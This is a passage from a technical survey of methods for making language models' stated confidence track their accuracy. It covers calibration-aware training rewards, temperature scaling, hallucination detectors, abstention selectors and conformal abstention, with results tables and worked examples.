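| Right or wrong only | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 61% |
| Squared error | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 22% |
| Bounded logarithmic | 36% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 23% |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 20% |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 28% |

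After training with the squared error, at most 22 in every 100 replies could be wrong answers with a confidence of 50% or more. The model's Brier score was 0.16, compared with 0.52 after right-or-wrong training. Better ranking accounts for a substantial part of this gain, since always stating 40% would give a score of 0.24. The critic was even better calibrated, but users see its estimate only if the developer runs this second network and displays the result.

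Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA's factual questions. Training with the squared error had raised discrimination from 0.56 to 0.70, so the ranking of answers by confidence transferred fairly well. It had also lowered the smoothed ECE from 0.82 to 0.46. They call this a transferable skill on a par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the ECE is close only to Gemini's 0.45 and is higher than Grok's 0.31. The model is right on only 6% of the questions, so its average confidence must still be around 50%, which is far too high. It answered at least 40 in every 100 questions wrongly with a confidence of 50% or more, down from about 80.

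A long solution can contain both sound and doubtful steps, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step. They had no labels for individual steps, so they had to combine the step confidences into one for the whole solution. Multiplying them hides overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, which may be about right for a solution with several errors, even though 80% is too high for many of its steps. Taking the lowest confidence instead rewards the model for finding the weakest step. Discrimination between right and wrong steps, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with the lowest confidence and to 0.74 with multiplication.

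### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues object that a reward combining accuracy and calibration sets the two goals against each other. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right replies than in its wrong ones, making the right replies more likely also raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that in this case the gradients for the two goals, the directions in which training for each goal would change the model, are partly opposed.

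The proof compares confidence with a fixed level of accuracy, although accuracy also rises during training. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence in its right replies and 70% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%, which is 30 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 82%, but the excess shrinks to 22 points. Raising accuracy alone can never increase the excess, because confidence in right and wrong replies differs by at most 100 points. The conflict also doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible policy, not how training reaches it.

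Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives the reply two separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the confidence tokens get

$$-\,\bigl|\,q-\lambda\bar c-(1-\lambda)\,c\,\bigr|$$

where c̄ is the share of right replies among several attempts at the same problem, and λ sets its weight. The group average is less noisy than the result of a single attempt, but only the single result distinguishes right replies from wrong ones.

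The table adds RLCR and DCPO to their results for Qwen3-8B on the same five sets of mathematics problems. PCE is again their measure of overconfidence.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| DCPO, group average only | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.229 |
| DCPO, single results only | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.122 |
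| DCPO, rewards not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 | 0.247 |

The right-or-wrong model reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO preserved its accuracy and RLCR lost about 4 points. RLCR lost more on some sets, such as the 2024 AIME competition, where it scored 32.8% and the other two scored at least 40%. DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR on average, but it ranked answers better. Its discrimination was 0.86 on the easier MATH-500 problems and 0.95 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.78 and 0.62 for RLCR. The AIME figures come from just 30 problems. On three sets of programming tasks, DCPO again matched the accuracy of right-or-wrong training and lowered the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.18.

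It is unclear how much RLCR usually reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a loss of under 1 point in the training domain, and Tan and colleagues' smaller model lost at most about 2 points on any of their four datasets. Both groups removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, while Ma and colleagues keep it in their own method, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

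DCPO's reward is also theoretically flawed because, as Tan and colleagues point out, it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight replies to a problem are right, the model can't tell which, and λ is one half. The target is 0.875 for each right reply and 0.375 for each wrong one. Under absolute error, the model does best by always stating 87.5%, although only 75% of the replies are right. Ma and colleagues' theorem on calibration assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward they use. This flaw may also have contributed to the poor result in the last row of the table, since RLCR also combines its rewards but had about half the ECE.

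### Improving the ranking directly

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, use the probability that the model gives to its own reply instead of its stated confidence. They measure how often a right reply has a higher average log-probability per token, ℓ, than a wrong reply to the same question. The discrimination figures above instead compare answers to different questions.

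They first show that GRPO, without its division by the standard deviation, already amounts to comparing pairs. For every right and wrong reply to a question, it tries to increase the gap

$$t=\ell_{\text{right}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}$$

and it pushes equally hard whatever the gap is. Widening a gap from 1 to 3 counts as much as turning a gap of −1 into 1, but only the second change corrects the order. Training can therefore keep making progress on pairs it already ranks correctly while others get worse.

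Their method, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), replaces this with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−t/τ)), which pushes on a pair in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(t/τ)). With τ = 0.5, the value they use for their larger model, these are the relative weights.

| Gap t | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong reply ahead) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 |

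CAPO comes with a guarantee from earlier work on ranking. If the average logistic loss is within x of its minimum, the share of correctly ordered pairs is within x/ln 2 of the best possible. For example, with an excess loss of 0.01, the share is at most about 1.4 percentage points below the best possible. GRPO's linear loss has no such guarantee. However, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning will get close to the minimum loss or that accuracy will improve.

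Wang and colleagues had to discard some of the training signal to keep CAPO stable. They ignored right replies that were very improbable under the starting model, which were probably lucky, and wrong replies that were very predictable under it, which may have contained only a small mistake. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell. The filter alone did not improve the ranking under GRPO.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, the share of correctly ordered pairs after CAPO was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 after GRPO. Accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. When the models abstained on replies with low ℓ, those trained with CAPO gave fewer wrong answers than those trained with GRPO at the same coverage. Better ranking explains the drop in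 confident mistakes, since lowering the confidence of every reply equally would leave the order unchanged.

Wang and colleagues don't report expected calibration error (ECE) because an average log-probability isn't an estimate of the chance of being right. A developer can use the average to decide which replies to withhold, but would have to convert it into a percentage after training before showing it to users.

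### Rewards without an answer key

All these methods depend on knowing which answers are right. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's own confidence as the reward. Its method, RLSF, generates ten replies to each question, each starting with a different token. It scores each reply by the average gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85. The higher-scoring replies become the preferred examples for either PPO, by way of a reward model, or direct preference optimization (DPO).

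This reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. It can improve accuracy if the model is usually more confident in its right answers, but it will also reinforce confident mistakes. Each cell below shows accuracy and ECE.

| Model and questions | Before | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (DeepSeek R1 distillation), GSM8K | 53.7%, 0.43 | 58.6%, 0.42 | 50.7%, 0.38 |
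| Qwen2.5-7B (DeepSeek R1 distillation), MultiArith | 79.4%, 0.21 | 78.1%, 0.18 | 71.6%, 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 0.12 | 88.1%, 0.13 | 84.7%, 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1%, 0.07 | 98.8%, 0.08 | 96.1%, 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 0.16 | 97.0%, 0.05 | 97.1%, 0.19 |

On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 54.5% to 61.1%, and its ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.20. ECE fell slightly less than accuracy rose, so the additional right answers could account for the entire drop in ECE. The same is true of Qwen on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 5 points and ECE fell by only 1.

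On ARC Easy, where ECE improved most, RLSF with PPO evidently helped for a different reason, by making an underconfident model more confident. Gemma was right on 97% of those questions, and overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the 3% error rate, so its ECE of 0.16 must have come mostly from underconfidence. Raising confidence would harm a model that is already too sure of its wrong answers. Van Niekerk and colleagues give one example in which training lowered the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 71%, but they don't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones overall.

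## Correcting confidence after training

Developers can also correct a model's confidence without retraining it with new rewards. They run the model on held-out questions, which have known answers and weren't used in its training, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. They then fit a formula that corrects the raw confidence. The usual formulas don't change the model's answers.

The most popular formula is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The same adjustment largely repaired the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models. The developer chooses the T with the lowest cross-entropy, a proper loss, on the held-out questions. Because T is the only adjustable number, the formula is unlikely to overfit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommended temperature scaling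 for overconfident classifiers, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it back to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

When a model chooses between two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 81 to 1 become 9 to 1.

| Questions | Raw confidence | Right answers | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
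| 100 | 98.8% | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 75 | 75% |
| 100 | 69.2% | 60 | 60% |

The ECE falls from 0.11 to zero, although real data never fit this neatly. The average corrected confidence is 75%, equal to the model's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro mention another way to fit T, which is to choose it specifically so that average confidence matches accuracy.

Other maps are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the confidences up or down. Histogram binning sorts the raw confidences into bins and replaces each one with the accuracy in its bin. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but the corrected confidence never falls as the raw one rises. Matrix scaling mixes the logits of different options and can change which answer has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear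 map of the logits that never changes the top answer.

### What a new scale cannot change

Suppose a user wants to see only answers with at least 80% confidence. With the raw confidence numbers, the model in the example answers 200 questions and gets 17.5% of them wrong. With the corrected numbers, it answers 100 and gets 10% wrong. The correction makes a fixed threshold mean what the user expects, but the developer could have selected the same 100 answers by setting a 95% threshold on the raw numbers.

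This holds for any map h that is strictly increasing, because

$$s_i>s_j\iff h(s_i)>h(s_j)$$

for any two raw confidences. The most confident third of the answers is the same third before and after the correction, and it contains the same errors. In the example, the error rate is 10% at a coverage of one third, 17.5% at two thirds and 25% at full coverage, whatever the temperature. The ten wrong answers in the first row have the same confidence as the 90 right ones, so no map that uses only the confidence can tell them apart.

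Discrimination, often called AUROC, is unchanged for the same reason, since it depends only on how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example, it is 0.68 before and after the correction. *proxymate* (2026), which includes this proof, concludes that fixing poor discrimination requires a different score or model rather than a better map.

The argument does not cover some corrections. Isotonic regression can merge different confidences into ties, and histogram binning can reverse their order, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) treats as creating a new score. Temperature scaling can also reorder answers to different questions when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives its first choice 60% on a question with one rival answer at 40%, and 62% on a question with 38 rivals at 1% each. At a temperature of 2, the first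 confidence becomes 55% and the second 17%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites work in which temperature scaling improved the choice of which answers to withhold.

In practice, recalibration usually changes the ranking very little. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models with a Platt-type map. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training, but discrimination changed by at most 0.003 for any model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in models that analyze program code, where large reductions in ECE rarely led to better decisions about which outputs to accept.

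### Calibration without discrimination in HalluScan

A score can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless for finding errors. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods of detecting hallucinations on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The questions came from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Each method scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be false.

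| Detector | What it uses | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over five samples | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment | A model that checks claims against a text | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Self-consistency | Agreement between five samples | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's rating of its own claims | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge | Another language model's assessment | 0.392 | 0.510 |
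| Retrieval | Evidence from a search | 0.510 | 0.454 |

The best calibrated detector was barely better than chance at ranking true and false answers, while the best at ranking them had an ECE of 0.390. About 56% of all the answers were false. A detector that gave every answer that same probability of being false would have an ECE of zero and a discrimination of 0.5, like Dawid's forecaster who always states the yearly average.

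The figure for semantic entropy needs some caution because the raw scores were slightly higher for correct answers, when they should have been lower. Cherif reversed them, along with those of the judge and retrieval detectors. Someone who deployed the detector as designed would have got worse results. Self-evaluation has a less serious defect, since a developer with enough labelled answers could correct its scale without changing how it ranks answers.

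### Repeated samples and internal signals

Improving the ranking requires information that the original confidence lacks. Repeated sampling is one source, because a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Self-consistency measures the average agreement between pairs of samples. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If a share p_k of the samples falls in group k, the entropy is

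$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the values for five short answers.

| Five samples | Share of top answer | Pairs that agree | Scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Three and two | 60% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Three, one and one | 60% | 30% | 0.59 |
| All different | 20% | 0% | 1 |

The middle rows have the same top share but different entropies, so the measures can rank answers differently. All the measures depend on errors varying more than correct answers do. This was not true of Cherif's small models, which converged on common misconceptions when they were wrong and worded their correct answers in more varied ways.

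Researchers can also estimate confidence from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a given token. They train a small network, called a probe, to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right. A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, but it can detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the output.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary facts. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the highest logit among tokens that start an answer with the highest among tokens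 that start an abstention. The difference, which they call the margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, which means the model gave the answer token about 26 times the probability of the abstention token.

The margin already distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average discrimination of 0.81, yet it favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. To find the source, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component of the model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the others. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed, and noted which ones resisted. The components whose gates resisted made up 5.2% of the total in the median model. Those that favored answering generally acted in earlier layers,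 while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

A small network that read the selected components separately made the right choice in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin did. It abstained on 12.7% of the answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Part of this improvement could come from a better threshold, but a better threshold can't explain the 0.08 rise in discrimination. A network that read the same number of other components did no better than the margin. On two new sets of questions, the gain in accuracy averaged 6.9 points.

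The study covers only questions that the model should recognize as unanswerable. A question about a village baker's birthday is different because it has an answer, which the model lacks. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same components distinguish right from wrong answers to such questions.

### Learning which answers to show

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to screen its answers. They used Qwen3-14B, which answered short trivia questions without search. At threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention scored zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty scheme with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

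The first approach was to train the model with reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, in four variants run three times each. The second was to leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. The simplest filter measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, with or without a Platt-type correction fitted on 500 held-out questions. The learned selector was a copy of the model with a small add-on, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong and then corrected in the same way.

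The table shows averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. Each cell gives three values: coverage, the share of answers that were wrong, and the average score. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions that was not used in training or correction.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in prompt | 79%, 43%, −0.141 | 57%, 74%, −0.279 |
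| Best reinforcement learning variant | 28%, 22%, +0.009 | 10%, 49%, −0.023 |
| Filter, raw confidence | 71%, 36%, −0.075 | 51%, 70%, −0.229 |
| Filter, corrected confidence | 20%, 23%, +0.024 | 11%, 64%, −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 31%, 15%, +0.042 | 10%, 43%, −0.012 |

Correcting the filter's confidence turned a loss on TriviaQA into a small gain. It lowered the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left discrimination at 0.779, as expected from the order-preservation argument. The selector raised discrimination to 0.852. At the 65% threshold, it answered about as many questions as the corrected filter (roughly 40%), but only 16% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's. At 85%, the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, whereas the selector answered 21%. As a control, Terven and colleagues refit the filter's scale using the selector's 8,000 labels. This improved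 nothing, so the selector's advantage came from making new judgments of the questions and answers.

The differences between the reinforcement learning variants were inconsistent across runs. One difficulty is that training compares several replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, raising the threshold by 0.2 lowers every reward by 0.2 and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model learns about the penalty only from groups of replies that include both answers and abstentions. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning works worse in general, because the selector learned from four times as many questions. The selector's three runs still took less time, under two hours in total compared with almost 24 for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

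### Conformal abstention

None of these corrections guarantees an error rate on new questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) describes a method that does, under one assumption. The method measures confidence by how well a model's sampled responses agree, but it works with any confidence score.

The developer first sets aside n questions with known answers and records the model's confidence on each and whether its answer is right. For any threshold λ, let W(λ) be the number of these questions that the model answers wrongly with a confidence above λ. The developer picks the largest acceptable share of wrong answers, α, and then the lowest threshold for which

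$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The model answers a new question only if its confidence is above this threshold. The chance that it answers and is wrong is then at most α, averaged over possible draws of the held-out questions and the new question.

The method only needs the n + 1 questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, as they are if someone draws them independently from the same source. If the developer knew all n + 1 answers, they could choose the lowest threshold at which the model answers at most a share α of the questions wrongly. The new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being one of the wrong answers would be at most α. The developer doesn't know the new question's answer, but the +1 in the formula counts it as wrong in advance. The threshold is therefore at least as high as the one they would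 choose if they knew every answer, and a higher threshold never adds wrong answers.

The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence, but an uninformative score means the model can answer fewer questions. If a model is right half the time and its confidence is random, a limit of 5% allows it to answer about 10% of questions, and half of those answers will be wrong. This satisfies the guarantee because α limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A user who sees only the answers would prefer a limit on the share of answers that are wrong, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to provide.

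### New kinds of questions and small samples

All of these methods depend on the held-out questions resembling the ones users ask. On NQ-Open, every method that Terven and colleagues tested scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.787, but its confidence percentages were too high. At the 85% threshold, 34% of its answers were wrong, when at most 15% should have been. Some of the shortfall may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A partial human review raised the selector's average score from −0.012 to −0.004.

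HalluScan reports a more extreme case, in which the small models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions and 2.5% of the school science questions. A threshold for detecting errors, tuned on TruthfulQA, had an F1 score of 0.06 out of 1 on the science questions. Flagging every science answer as false would have scored about 0.05.

Conformal guarantees also fail when the data are not exchangeable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studied a related method that filters claims, and found that its guarantee frequently failed when the held-out data came from a different source. The guarantee may fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that reliability suffered if the developer changed a model's temperature or the numerical precision of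 its parameters after setting the threshold.

Too few held-out questions cause different problems. With a limit of 5%, the conformal formula allows the following numbers of wrong answers.

| Held-out questions | Wrong answers allowed above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | The model must always abstain |
| 19 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 |
| 499 | 24 |

When data are scarce, the conformal method errs on the safe side by withholding answers, but temperature scaling can make the model overconfident. If the model gets every held-out question right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted model will assign 100% confidence to all its answers. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above so that the correction can't add confidence.

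### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling, including the two-answer check on SimpleQA, can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's usual answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

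They tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives discrimination averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability that the answer is "True" | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

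Semantic entropy fell below chance because the model's sampled answers all agree in meaning when it makes these errors, but vary on some questions it gets right. The probe's performance fell much less, so the hidden state carries some information that sampling doesn't capture. The probe's advantage comes partly from training on labelled answers from the same question set.

The last row adds a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. This helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to science questions, adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised discrimination on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. A developer who can run that Llama model might do better to ask it the questions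 directly. But adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also raised discrimination, to 0.85, although a probe on that model alone did slightly worse than the original probe.
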